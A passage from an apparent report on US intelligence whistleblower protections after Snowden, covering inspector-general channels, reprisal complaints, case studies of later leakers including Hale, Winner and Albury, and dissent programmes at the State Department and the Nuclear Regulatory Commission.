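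Congress also wrote the directive's appeal panel of three inspectors general into statute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019) proposed this, and the panel now appears in section 3236 of title 50. Contractor employees can apply to the panel.

### A contractor in Snowden's position today

The law would now protect a Booz Allen analyst who told a supervisor, the NSA's inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee that the agency was illegally collecting Americans' phone records. Neither the company nor the NSA could lawfully retaliate as long as the analyst's belief was reasonable, even if it turned out to be wrong. The law excludes disagreements over policy, but according to the Congressional Research Service, that exclusion does not apply where there is a reasonable concern about legality or constitutionality.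 Snowden could probably have met that standard, since a federal appeals court later agreed with him about the phone records.

If the company fired the analyst anyway, the analyst could complain to an inspector general and, if that failed, ask for a panel to review the case. Both can recommend a remedy, but section 3234 names no official with the power to order a private company to take someone back. The older law for defence contractors named one, and it let the employee ask for a jury trial if the agency refused a remedy. An NSA contractor's employee is therefore protected for many more kinds of report than in May 2013, but has a weaker remedy for the few kinds that the older law covered.

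The report must also be lawful, and taking classified evidence to Congress lawfully can require instructions from the intelligence agencies. In 2025 one complainant waited months for those instructions.

### How often reprisal complaints succeed

The best-known figures come from a review the government never finished, in which the Intelligence Community inspector general's office examined how six agencies had handled 190 complaints of reprisal. Poulsen (2018), in *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, reported that the agencies had found for the whistleblower only once, in a Defense Intelligence Agency case that took 742 days. (NTD later misreported this as the average.) A complaint from 2010 still had no ruling. According to Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, the complaints dated from 2010 to 2016, and the agencies investigated only 61 of them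 and ruled 57 unsubstantiated.

A success rate of one in 190 is alarming, but we don't know how many of the complaints had merit. The agencies may have had good reasons to turn away some of the 129 they did not investigate. The period also begins more than two years before Obama's directive, and for the last three and a half years of the period, contractor employees had little or no protection for their jobs. The Daily Beast reported that the office's acting head, Wayne Stone, stopped the review in April 2017 after learning that one of the inspectors was a whistleblower with his own federal case. That was a conflict of interest, but Stone could have assigned someone else to check the work and finish it.

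From October 2025 to March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General completed six reprisal investigations and partly upheld one complaint, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). In that case, an ODNI employee alleged that they were twice denied promotion and not paid for some work because of a protected report. The inspector general referred the matter to ODNI's chief operating officer with one recommendation.

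One of the five complaints the office rejected came from a contractor employee, who said that two ODNI officials had cut off the employee's access to computer systems and recommended that the main contractor end the employee's contract. Judging by the case numbers, the office probably opened four of the six investigations, including this one, in 2023. Appeals are also slow. In those six months the office received five new requests for a panel and closed three, and it was still evaluating 28 at the end of the period.

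### The Ukraine complaint

The urgent-concern procedure, the 1998 route to Congress, had its most public test in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used a July phone call to press Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, then the Intelligence Community's inspector general, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Maguire had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, but he consulted lawyers instead.

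On 3 September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern. It reasoned that the alleged conduct did not relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority, so Maguire had no duty to send the complaint to Congress. This reading of the text was arguable, because a president's call to a foreign leader is not obviously an intelligence activity. But lawyers who answered to the president had decided whether Congress would receive a complaint about him.

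In a letter on 9 September, Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed. The committee issued a subpoena, and on 24 September the House speaker announced an impeachment inquiry. Maguire then gave the complaint to Congress and made it public on 26 September, 45 days after the officer filed it. The procedure should have taken no more than 21 days. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson.

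ODNI has since accused Atkinson of turning the whistleblower process into a weapon, in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). According to the release, he interviewed only four people, none with first-hand knowledge of the call, and never asked for the record of it. The complainant, a registered Democrat, also failed to tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic staff on the House committee.

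That omission is a fair criticism of the complainant. The objections to the evidence are weaker, because Atkinson had only to judge, within 14 days, whether the complaint appeared credible. The White House's own record of the call, released on 25 September 2019, shows Trump asking Zelensky to look into Joe Biden.

The Justice Department would now find it harder to intervene in this way. The current statute gives the inspector general "sole authority" to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern, as quoted in a letter from Whistleblower Aid (2026), a non-profit that represents whistleblowers. The definition still requires the complaint to involve an intelligence activity, so another inspector general might reject a similar complaint.

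### The inspectors general after January 2025

Trump began his second term by dismissing inspectors general across the government, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who discussed the firings in *Trump Admin Attacks on Inspectors General with Cristin Dorgelo and Rob Storch* (McBrien, Dorgelo and colleagues, 2025). Storch's office had audited Trailblazer and received complaints from NSA staff under the 1998 Act. By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). A federal court ruled the first mass firing unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone.

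Inspector general offices have also shrunk. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump* summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that they had lost about 16.6 per cent of their staff since January 2025, a steeper fall than in the government as a whole. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the offices in Cabinet departments were completing fewer audits and investigations. Estimates of how many presidentially appointed inspector general posts are vacant vary. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* puts the share at over 55 per cent, while Miller told a Senate committee that it was above 75 per cent as of October.

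These figures cover the whole government, and most of the offices have nothing to do with intelligence. People also still use the Intelligence Community's hotline, which registered 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, up from 247 in the previous six. But 101 of them came from members of the public and only 17 from people at the NSA, which has its own inspector general, so the increase is weak evidence that intelligence staff trust the system.

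A more direct dispute concerns the independence of the Intelligence Community's inspector general. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office while he continued to report to her. Representative Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, said this raised "troubling questions" about the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary replied that Kirk was part of a transition team and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by the office's existing staff.

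### The complaint about Gabbard

By then the office already had a complaint about Gabbard herself. According to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), the complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

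The complainant submitted a single page in mid-April 2025 and completed the filing on 21 May, according to Whistleblower Aid, which represents them. In early June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, ruled that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. The complainant could therefore take the allegations to the intelligence committees after getting instructions from Gabbard on how to do so securely, and asked for those instructions on 6 June. Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. Neither finding removed the complainant's right to go to Congress, and Johnson's office kept asking ODNI for the instructions at least once a month.

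Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October, raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She approved delivery of the complaint on 30 January 2026. On 3 February, members of the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees) were able to read it, but they could not take notes and had to hand it back.

Gabbard's office denied obstructing the complaint. She told Fox she had not known that instructions were outstanding. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reported that officials attributed the delay to the complaint's classification, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general. ODNI's general counsel, Jack Dever, argued that the law sets no deadline for the instructions, and that delivering the complaint to the Gang of Eight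 had met the duty to inform Congress. Fox said he would not have found the complaint urgent himself, but had respected Johnson's ruling.

The classification was a serious difficulty. Fox described the underlying intelligence as the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint, and said the agency would normally brief the Gang of Eight on it only orally. Still, his office had managed to get another highly sensitive complaint hand-carried to Congress in 2020. Dever was right that the statute contains no deadline, a weakness that dates from 1998. Without one, the person the complaint concerned controlled when the complainant could speak to Congress.

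The senior Democrats on the two committees wrote in a letter of 24 February that the complainant still had no instructions, even after the delivery that month. They also said that ODNI had refused to show them the unredacted intelligence report, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. Sen. Mark Warner's office published the letter as *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). PBS News reported that Republicans rejected the complaint. The allegations may well be weak, but the procedure is meant to let members of Congress judge that themselves.

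DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* that an acting director was in place by June 2026. Curlee (2026) notes in *After Good Faith* that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The party that protested about the delay will therefore take control of both intelligence committees in January.

### The present channel on the five tests

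The law now protects both the jobs and the security clearances of contractor employees like Snowden who report through protected channels. This is the clearest improvement since his time.

The law protects someone who reasonably believes that a programme is illegal from reprisal, but generally not someone who thinks a lawful programme is wrong. Getting a complaint to Congress as an urgent concern is even harder. The Intelligence Community Inspector General received seven such complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none reached Congress through this procedure. Two complainants were ineligible, one withdrew and one case remained open. Inspector General Fox ruled that the other three complaints were not urgent concerns.

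One of those three, the closest of the seven to Snowden's objection, alleged that an employee had told a subordinate to spy on Americans. Fox found that no collection had taken place and that witnesses contradicted the complainant. Those may be sound reasons to doubt a complaint, but they concern its credibility more than its subject. This matters because a complainant can still go to the committees if an urgent concern does not appear credible, but a finding that the complaint is not an urgent concern ends the procedure.

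The channel is not very independent. Fox reported "substantive delays" in obtaining information. His office often has to request records from parts of an agency that may be close to the people under investigation, or "even led by" them. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and the Gabbard case showed that a director can hold up a complaint by not answering.

The panel gives most complainants a review from outside their own agency, but it can only recommend a remedy, so the channel still fails the test on reprisal. The backlog of 28 requests makes even a recommendation hard to obtain.

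Complainants usually learn whether their complaint qualifies as an urgent concern, and Fox's office reported notifying the people whose cases it closed. But Whistleblower Aid says nobody told the complainant in the Gabbard case about Johnson's second ruling. They learned of it eight months later, from Fox's letter to Congress.

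## People who leaked on grounds of conscience after Snowden

Protection for intelligence staff grew in stages, so the people who leaked after Snowden had different amounts of it. If protection strongly affected behaviour, well-protected staff would mostly report internally, and most leaks would come from unprotected people. There were too few prosecutions to tell whether that happened, but the court records indicate what each person objected to, whether they tried an official channel first, and whether anyone they could have reported to had the power to act.

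### Three contractor employees

Daniel Hale's legal position was the closest to Snowden's. As an Air Force analyst in Afghanistan in 2012, he located mobile phones so that drones could track, and sometimes kill, the people carrying them. He left the military in 2013 and worked for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison for Disclosing Classified*, he printed 36 documents there, 23 of them unrelated to his work, and gave at least 17 to a reporter or the reporter's news outlet. In February 2014, he printed the first six that the outlet later published.

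Hale had no job protection if he reported a concern, and at most some protection for his clearance. He did not give this as a reason for leaking. In his letter to the judge, included in Sparrow Media's *Sentenced to 45 Months in Federal Prison, Former Air Force Intelligence Analyst* (2021), he wrote that he had obeyed orders in Afghanistan "for fear of repercussion", but he did not mention making a complaint or worrying about losing his contractor job. He wrote mostly about the killing. One strike missed a suspected bomb maker in a car and killed the man's five-year-old daughter. Hale conceded that the rules of engagement might have permitted an earlier strike, in which he helped kill a group of armed men drinking tea.

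An inspector general could perhaps have examined how the military classified people killed in strikes. Hale believed that it nearly always recorded them as enemies unless someone proved otherwise, while the president was assuring the public that strikes required "near certainty" that no civilians were present. But Hale thought the whole programme was wrong, and no inspector general could have ended a policy that the president had publicly defended.

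iNFOnews reported that Judge Liam O'Grady told Hale he could instead have resigned from the military or told his commanders that he would no longer do the work. Neither step would have let Hale report anything, only stop taking part, and he had already left the military when he printed the documents. According to The Intercept (2021), O'Grady also said that Hale "could have been a whistleblower" without taking documents. Hale had tried something close to that before he took the contractor job, when he spoke out as an anti-war activist.

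Reality Winner worked for a contractor at a government facility in Georgia. On 9 May 2017, less than three months after starting, she printed a top-secret report and mailed it to a news outlet the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials to a News Outlet*. It was an NSA report on Russian hacking aimed at the 2016 election. If she had reported internally, official policy would have protected her clearance from retaliation, but Congress did not protect contractors' jobs until January 2018.

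It is unclear what Winner would have reported to an inspector general, because the document described the conduct of a foreign government, which an American inspector general has no power to investigate. She could have complained that officials were withholding information that voters needed, but that, like Manning's concern about the war logs, would have been an objection to secrecy itself.

Charles Littlejohn had the job protection that Snowden lacked. He worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's last employer, on a contract with the Internal Revenue Service. Between 2018 and 2020 he took tax records belonging to Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and gave them to *The New York Times* and ProPublica. The contractor law that Congress extended in 2013 covered him because his work did not involve intelligence, and it gave him the right to sue over a reprisal. But it protected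 reports of misconduct, and much of what he exposed was wealthy people lawfully paying little tax. He said he believed the leak would serve the public interest. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

### An FBI agent and a Treasury official

According to his lawyers, Terry Albury, an FBI agent in Minneapolis, raised objections at work long before he leaked anything. The Intercept's *As FBI Whistleblower Terry Albury Faces Sentencing, His Lawyers Say He Was* (2018) reports that he came to believe, while working in California after the attacks of September 2001, that the Bureau was investigating Muslims on weak evidence. When he objected, colleagues or superiors told him repeatedly that the legitimacy of the cases was "not his concern". Later, in Minneapolis, he wrote a paper proposing that agents build trust with local Muslims, as a neighbourhood police officer might.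 He never submitted it because, his lawyers said, several incidents had convinced him that it would "fall on deaf ears" and might brand him a traitor.

From February 2016 to August 2017, Albury took information from more than 70 documents, about 50 of them classified, and gave some of it to a reporter. Prosecutors wrote in the Department of Justice's *Government's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2018) that he had never filed a formal complaint, asked for a transfer or approached the department's inspector general. The US attorney went further in the Department of Justice's *Former FBI Agent Sentenced for Leaking Classified Information*, saying that Albury "made no attempts" to use any legitimate whistleblower process. Both statements could be true even if Albury had raised concerns, since questioning a case with colleagues is not a complaint that anyone must record.

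In December 2016, while Albury was copying documents, Congress extended the FBI's whistleblower protections to cover reports to ordinary supervisors. He carried on until agents searched his home eight months later. This is weak evidence that protection makes no difference, because he had already broken the law and may not have heard of the change. His earlier decision to withhold his paper is more informative. He expected his superiors to ignore it and to think worse of him, and a ban on reprisal would have addressed only part of the second fear.

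Albury was probably the person in this group most likely to have reported internally if he had had a better channel. He wanted changes in how the FBI worked, and he had written some of them down. An independent official could have checked whether the evidence justified particular investigations. Abuse of authority is a recognised subject for a complaint, so he had a reasonable case to make, even though much of what troubled him may have been within the FBI's rules. Prosecutors disagreed, saying that the documents he took recorded "no 'abuse' of any sort".

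According to Nicodemus, Natalie Edwards says she went to the media only after unsuccessfully pursuing whistleblower complaints within the Treasury. She was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects confidential reports from banks about suspicious transactions. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison For Unlawfully*, she passed such reports to a journalist from about October 2017 until her arrest a year later, and the journalist's employer based about 12 articles on them. Nicodemus puts the number of reports at 2,100. They became the basis of the "FinCEN Files", an international investigation of money laundering led by BuzzFeed News.

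Edwards had better legal protection than anyone at the NSA. FinCEN is not an intelligence agency, so the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covered her, and she could challenge a reprisal before the Merit Systems Protection Board. But the board had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 until March 2022, a period that includes her entire leak.

The prosecutors did not mention her complaints in their announcement, so it neither supports nor contradicts her account of them. They did praise the Treasury's inspector general for helping to investigate her. The office had good reason to help, because disclosing a bank's report without authority is a serious crime. Still, Treasury staff who knew she had complained before she leaked could easily have become more wary of approaching that office.

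It is also unclear how far her leak continued her complaint. Many of the reports concerned people and organisations outside the Treasury, including Trump's former campaign chairman Paul Manafort and the Russian embassy. Even if the department had accepted everything she said about its own conduct, those reports would have stayed confidential.

### Laatsch, Teixeira and Schulte

Nathan Laatsch was a civil servant in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which works to detect people who take secrets. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information. He wrote that the administration's recent actions were "extremely disturbing" and that he meant to support values the United States had once stood for, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An undercover FBI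 agent replied, and on 1 May Laatsch left a thumb drive containing nine typed documents in a Virginia park. The FBI arrested him on 29 May when he delivered more. *The Washington Post* identified the country as Germany, according to ClearanceJobs.

Laatsch used the language of conscience, but this history does not count him as a conscience-motivated leaker because he tried to give the documents to a foreign state rather than the public, and they were not evidence of the conduct that disturbed him. In a message quoted in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information to Foreign* (2025), he called them "a decent sample size", meant to show the range of material he could supply. He then asked for citizenship in return for more, and said he was "not opposed to other compensation". He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces up to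 life in prison.

By 2025 the law protected Laatsch's job and clearance if he made a lawful report. But an inspector general could not have acted on a general disagreement with an administration's values. If Laatsch had witnessed specific unlawful acts, he could have reported them, but nothing in the published court records suggests that he tried.

Jack Teixeira and Joshua Schulte are easier to exclude. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with friends on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. He did it to show them what he knew about the war in Ukraine and other events, not to expose anything he thought the government had done wrong. Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. Prosecutors argued that he wanted revenge after a feud with a colleague and his managers. He denied being the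 source, so he never claimed conscience as his reason.

### Frances Haugen and the securities regulator

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, could report to an outside regulator, an option none of the government leakers had. Before leaving the company in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including research suggesting that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. She also gave documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021.

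The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids employers to punish people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and lets those people sue in federal court if they are punished. The SEC's rules also forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep staff from contacting it. This channel does well on three of the five tests, because it covers employees of private companies, the SEC is independent of those companies, and a court can remedy reprisal. It does less well on letting people learn the outcome of their reports, because the SEC investigates in confidence.

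The remaining test is whether the channel covers the objection. Haugen's main objection was that Facebook put profit ahead of its users' safety, which is not in itself a securities violation. Her lawyers therefore turned an objection to a lawful policy into a complaint about a breach of law by arguing that Facebook had misled investors, because its public statements conflicted with its own research. Intelligence staff can sometimes do the same, since lying to Congress counts as an "urgent concern", but agencies make far fewer public statements that a complainant could show to be false.

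Haugen went to the press as well as the SEC. She had been in touch with a *Journal* reporter since late 2020, well before her lawyers filed the complaints. She later told a British parliamentary committee that she had repeatedly warned colleagues that important safety teams were understaffed, and that by the end she had lost faith in her chain of command. She wanted public pressure and new laws as well as an investigation, and the SEC could offer only the investigation.

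The law also did not protect everything she did. In a 2011 case about two Boeing auditors who had talked to a newspaper, a federal appeals court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier law protecting corporate whistleblowers, did not cover leaks to the media. A Facebook executive told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate, but this promise did not cover her disclosures to the newspaper.

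The SEC's protection probably explains little of why Hale went to prison and Haugen did not. The Espionage Act did not apply to Haugen's documents because they were company property, not state secrets. She had also left her job, so protection against dismissal mattered less.

### The cases compared

| Person and status | Protection in force | Channel tried before leaking | Breach of law or policy? | Amount taken | Outcome |
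|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale, intelligence contractor's employee | Clearance at most | None described | Mainly policy | 36 documents printed, at least 17 passed on | 45 months |
| Albury, FBI agent | FBI's own rules, wider from December 2016 | Objections at work; no formal complaint | Mainly policy, with claims of abuse of authority | Material from over 70 documents | 48 months |
| Winner, intelligence contractor's employee | Clearance only | None reported | Neither; the report concerned Russia's conduct | One report | 63 months |
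| Edwards, Treasury official | 1989 Act, but the board could not decide appeals | Complaints inside the Treasury, by her account | Suspected breaches, many by people outside government | Thousands of files saved; 2,100 bank reports leaked | 6 months |
| Littlejohn, tax agency contractor's employee | Job, with a right to sue | None reported | Mainly policy | Tax records of thousands of people | 5 years |
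| Laatsch, defence intelligence civil servant | Job and clearance | None reported | Policy | Nine documents on the first drive, then more | Guilty plea; sentencing due January 2027 |
| Haugen, Facebook employee | Securities law, with a right to sue | Warnings at work; SEC complaints came after her first contact with a reporter | Policy, presented as a breach of law | Tens of thousands of pages | No prosecution |

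People leaked under every level of protection in the table. Hale and Winner, the two who worked for intelligence contractors, both leaked before the 2018 law. The table has no later contractor case, but two people are far too few to credit the law for that, and neither said that fear of dismissal was the reason they leaked.

The type of objection seems to matter more than the level of protection. Hale, Littlejohn and Laatsch objected mainly to policy, and Winner's document did not concern misconduct by her agency. A stronger ban on reprisal would have protected these four if they had complained internally, but the recipient probably could not have acted on their complaints. Albury and Edwards had more that an inspector general could investigate, and they are the two government employees said to have raised something internally first.

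### How far to trust stated motives

All six people prosecuted in these cases pleaded guilty, so no jury heard evidence about why they acted. Most of what we know about their motives comes from documents written to influence sentencing. Defence lawyers have an incentive to describe their clients as conscientious, and prosecutors to describe them as selfish or reckless.

Hale wrote that he took the contractor job for the money and then could not live with his part in the killing. He described an evening when co-workers sneered at footage of past strikes while he said nothing. Prosecutors maintained that he took the job to steal documents and "ingratiate himself" with journalists, according to The Dissenter's *US Government Seeks Harshest Sentence Ever In Leak Case Against Drone Whistleblower*. He had been talking to the reporter since April 2013, while he was still in the Air Force, so he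 may have had a leak in mind when he took the job. But he could have wanted to please journalists and also been sincerely horrified by drone strikes.

Albury's explanation changed. His lawyers first told the court that he had acted because of racism inside the FBI and in its treatment of minorities. In 2021, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he told *The New York Times Magazine* that he had leaked as a public service to the people affected, not because of bias within the Bureau. The two explanations overlap a good deal, but only the first is easily confused with a personal grievance. Prosecutors doubted both, partly because he had kept dozens of documents at home, some on subjects such as counterintelligence priorities that had little to do with his stated concerns.

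Winner's supporters and prosecutors disagreed more sharply about her motives. The Intercept (2018), whose parent company contributed to her defence, called her a "conscience-driven whistleblower". The US attorney said she had "claimed to hate America" (Courthouse News Service, 2018). Even if she had said so in anger, that would not establish why she chose to leak that particular report, which many people would think Americans had a strong interest in reading.

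Regret expressed in court should be treated with the same caution. Jany reported in *Ex-FBI agent gets 4 years in prison for leaking sensitive documents to* that Albury said counselling had made him realise he should have chosen a different path. He may well have meant it, but Manning said something similar before her sentence and took a very different view once she was free.

### The people who never appear

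If Edwards's account is accurate, that one case disproves the claim that people who use official channels never go on to leak. But such cases, however many there are, cannot show whether official channels make leaks more or less common.

Court records alone cannot show whether complaining internally leads to leaking, because people who complain and do not leak never appear in them. In an invented example, 100 people at an agency have a serious objection. Ninety report it internally, and two of them leak because they are dissatisfied with the response. Of the ten who report nothing, one leaks. The courts see three leakers, two of whom had complained first, so a newspaper might reasonably conclude that complaining leads to leaking. Yet only about 2 per cent of those who complained leaked, against 10 per cent of those who stayed silent.

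Knowing about those 88 would help but would not settle the matter, because people who choose an official channel may be more patient or more loyal to the agency than those who don't, and so less likely to leak under any rules. To separate the channel's effect from its users' character, a researcher would need to compare similar staff with and without access to a credible channel.

The list also omits leakers whom investigators never identified and those whom prosecutors decided not to charge. Even for the people listed, the public record is incomplete. In Albury's case, prosecutors warned that comparing leak cases on public information was "of little utility" because many of the facts behind guilty pleas remain classified. They were arguing about the length of his sentence, but the warning also applies to judging whether an internal channel would have kept these people from leaking.

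## Dissent programmes and public-interest defences

Several of the people who leaked after Snowden objected mainly to policy, which the urgent-concern procedure excludes. A few federal agencies have dissent programmes, which let staff formally challenge a lawful decision and expect a reply. Canadian law and the European Court of Human Rights offer a limited defence to people who go public when internal reporting has failed or had no chance of working. British law gives intelligence staff no such defence.

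### The State Department's Dissent Channel

A leak helped bring about the oldest of these programmes, the State Department's Dissent Channel. In November 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone gave it to the press. *The State Department Dissent Channel* reports that President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the signers be fired. The department did not fire them. In February 1971 it told staff that they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty", and in April 1972 it made one office responsible for answering them. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* reports that department leaders hoped the channel would help address a rise in leaks across the government. One of them, William Macomber, said the right of dissent was very important but "we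 want to keep it in the house".

The State Department's Dissent Channel is open to US citizens whom the department employs directly, but not to employees of its contractors. Staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) could also use it before the Trump administration dismantled their agency. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, who work in the secretary of state's office. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reported that they have two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. They normally pass each message to the secretary and a few other senior officials. Messages must concern foreign policy, because staff now report fraud and mismanagement elsewhere.

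State Department policy forbids reprisal for using its dissent channel. An older text of its *Foreign Affairs Manual* also bars supervisors from criticising someone in a performance report for using the channel or for the views they expressed there. The department's inspector general investigates alleged breaches but can only recommend action. The Office of Special Counsel told the Project On Government Oversight that it was "untested" whether whistleblower law would protect use of a dissent channel.

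Confirmed cases of reprisal are few and mostly old, and the penalties were light. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia whose messages had criticised the Australian government. The board removed poor ratings from Purcell's file, and the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s the inspector general found that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had punished two subordinates for dissenting. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

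Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2017. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, later advised a colleague not to use it unless "this is the issue of her career". Former officials also told the Project On Government Oversight that staff who feel able to disagree in meetings need it less.

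### The messages that became public

| Subject | Signers | What they wanted | Effect on policy | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, June 2016 | 51 | Air strikes to push the Syrian government into negotiations | None; President Obama did not order the strikes | The text leaked |
| Travel ban, January 2017 | More than 1,000 | An end to the ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries | None apparent; courts blocked the first version | A draft leaked while staff were still signing |
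| Kabul, July 2021 | 23 | A faster evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States | Disputed | The press described it in August; some members of Congress read a redacted copy in 2023 |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | About 100 on one of several messages | A ceasefire and more public criticism of Israel | No end to US arms supplies | The press obtained or described several |

The official replies to these messages varied more than the results. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the people who wrote the Syria message and discussed their arguments. After the travel-ban message leaked, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Bethany Milton, its main author, told the Project On Government Oversight that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, but believed one other person had suffered for it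 and quietly retired.

The Kabul message is the hardest to judge. Embassy staff sent it on 13 July 2021, warning that the Taliban were advancing quickly. The White House announced evacuation flights for Afghan allies the next day, so officials must have begun planning them earlier. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that year that he had factored what he read into "my thinking and into my actions". That may be true, but the evacuation was still chaotic when Kabul fell a month later.

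These messages give a misleading picture of the channel. The public knows about them because they leaked, but most of the 404 messages in the department's archives are unknown to outsiders. A message with a thousand signers is also in effect a petition, and much harder to keep confidential. Less famous messages may have done better. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping offices were confusing American policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to the citation for an award he later received, his message led officials to reassess how they had organised the work, which was easier for them to change than the president's policy on Syria.

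Leaks of dissent messages also differ from Manning's and Snowden's because they usually reveal an argument against a policy rather than an archive of evidence. Berndt and Holzer nevertheless object that such leaks turn an apolitical tool into a political weapon. Thomas Boyatt accepted that view after criticising American policy on Cyprus in 1974. A House committee subpoenaed his memo, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept extracts mixed with other material. Boyatt did not give Congress or the press the original, and wrote after he retired that he had "been haunted by that decision since".

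The written rules on dissent remain in force. A section of the State Department manual with changes dated November 2025 still allows dissent in the same words as in 1971, and a department rule of September 2026 exempts internal dissent from the review that staff need before speaking publicly. But since April 2025 the manual has listed the Open Forum, a staff body meant to bring alternative views into policy debates, as "currently under review". More than 700 people reportedly signed a letter prepared for the Dissent Channel that opposed the dismantling of USAID. The press obtained the letter in March 2025, and the administration went ahead with the dismantling.

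Staff also seem less willing to speak candidly. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) drew on 1,061 responses from serving diplomats. Some said that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The association is a union in dispute with the administration, and members chose whether to respond, so the survey can't measure how common these problems are. Still, diplomats who are afraid to report accurately are unlikely to trust a promise that formal dissent is safe.

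### Differing Professional Opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Officials there must investigate the disagreement as well as reply to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out these steps:

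1. An employee or contractor disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position, and normally discusses it with managers first.
2. The person submits a written case, including the likely consequences if the agency does nothing. They may suggest panel members, and can stay confidential by having a manager submit the case for them.
3. The programme manager screens the submission, with a goal of 10 business days, and may try to settle the matter informally.
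4. A panel of specialists who are independent of the issue examines the evidence and writes a report.
5. A senior manager decides and explains the decision. The goal is 135 business days from submission.
6. An employee may appeal, usually to the agency's executive director, with a goal of 77 business days. A contractor may not.
7. After the case closes, the person can ask the agency to publish the file.

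Submitters must carry out assigned work throughout, even if they still disagree. The panel normally has at least three members. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* notes that submitters can nominate only one of them, so they cannot secure a sympathetic majority.

Few people use the process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) counted 28 cases in the ten years from 2004 and had decided 24 of them, but did not say how many of those decisions changed its position. Some cases have led to changes. In 2019 an employee lost at first but appealed, and the agency then revised several of its procedures on reactor fuel. Staff use a related process for objecting to draft decisions about five times as often, perhaps because it is simpler and managers can still change a draft.

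The commission also surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there in 2014. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey left out everyone who had quit, including anyone who quit because of how the agency had treated them.

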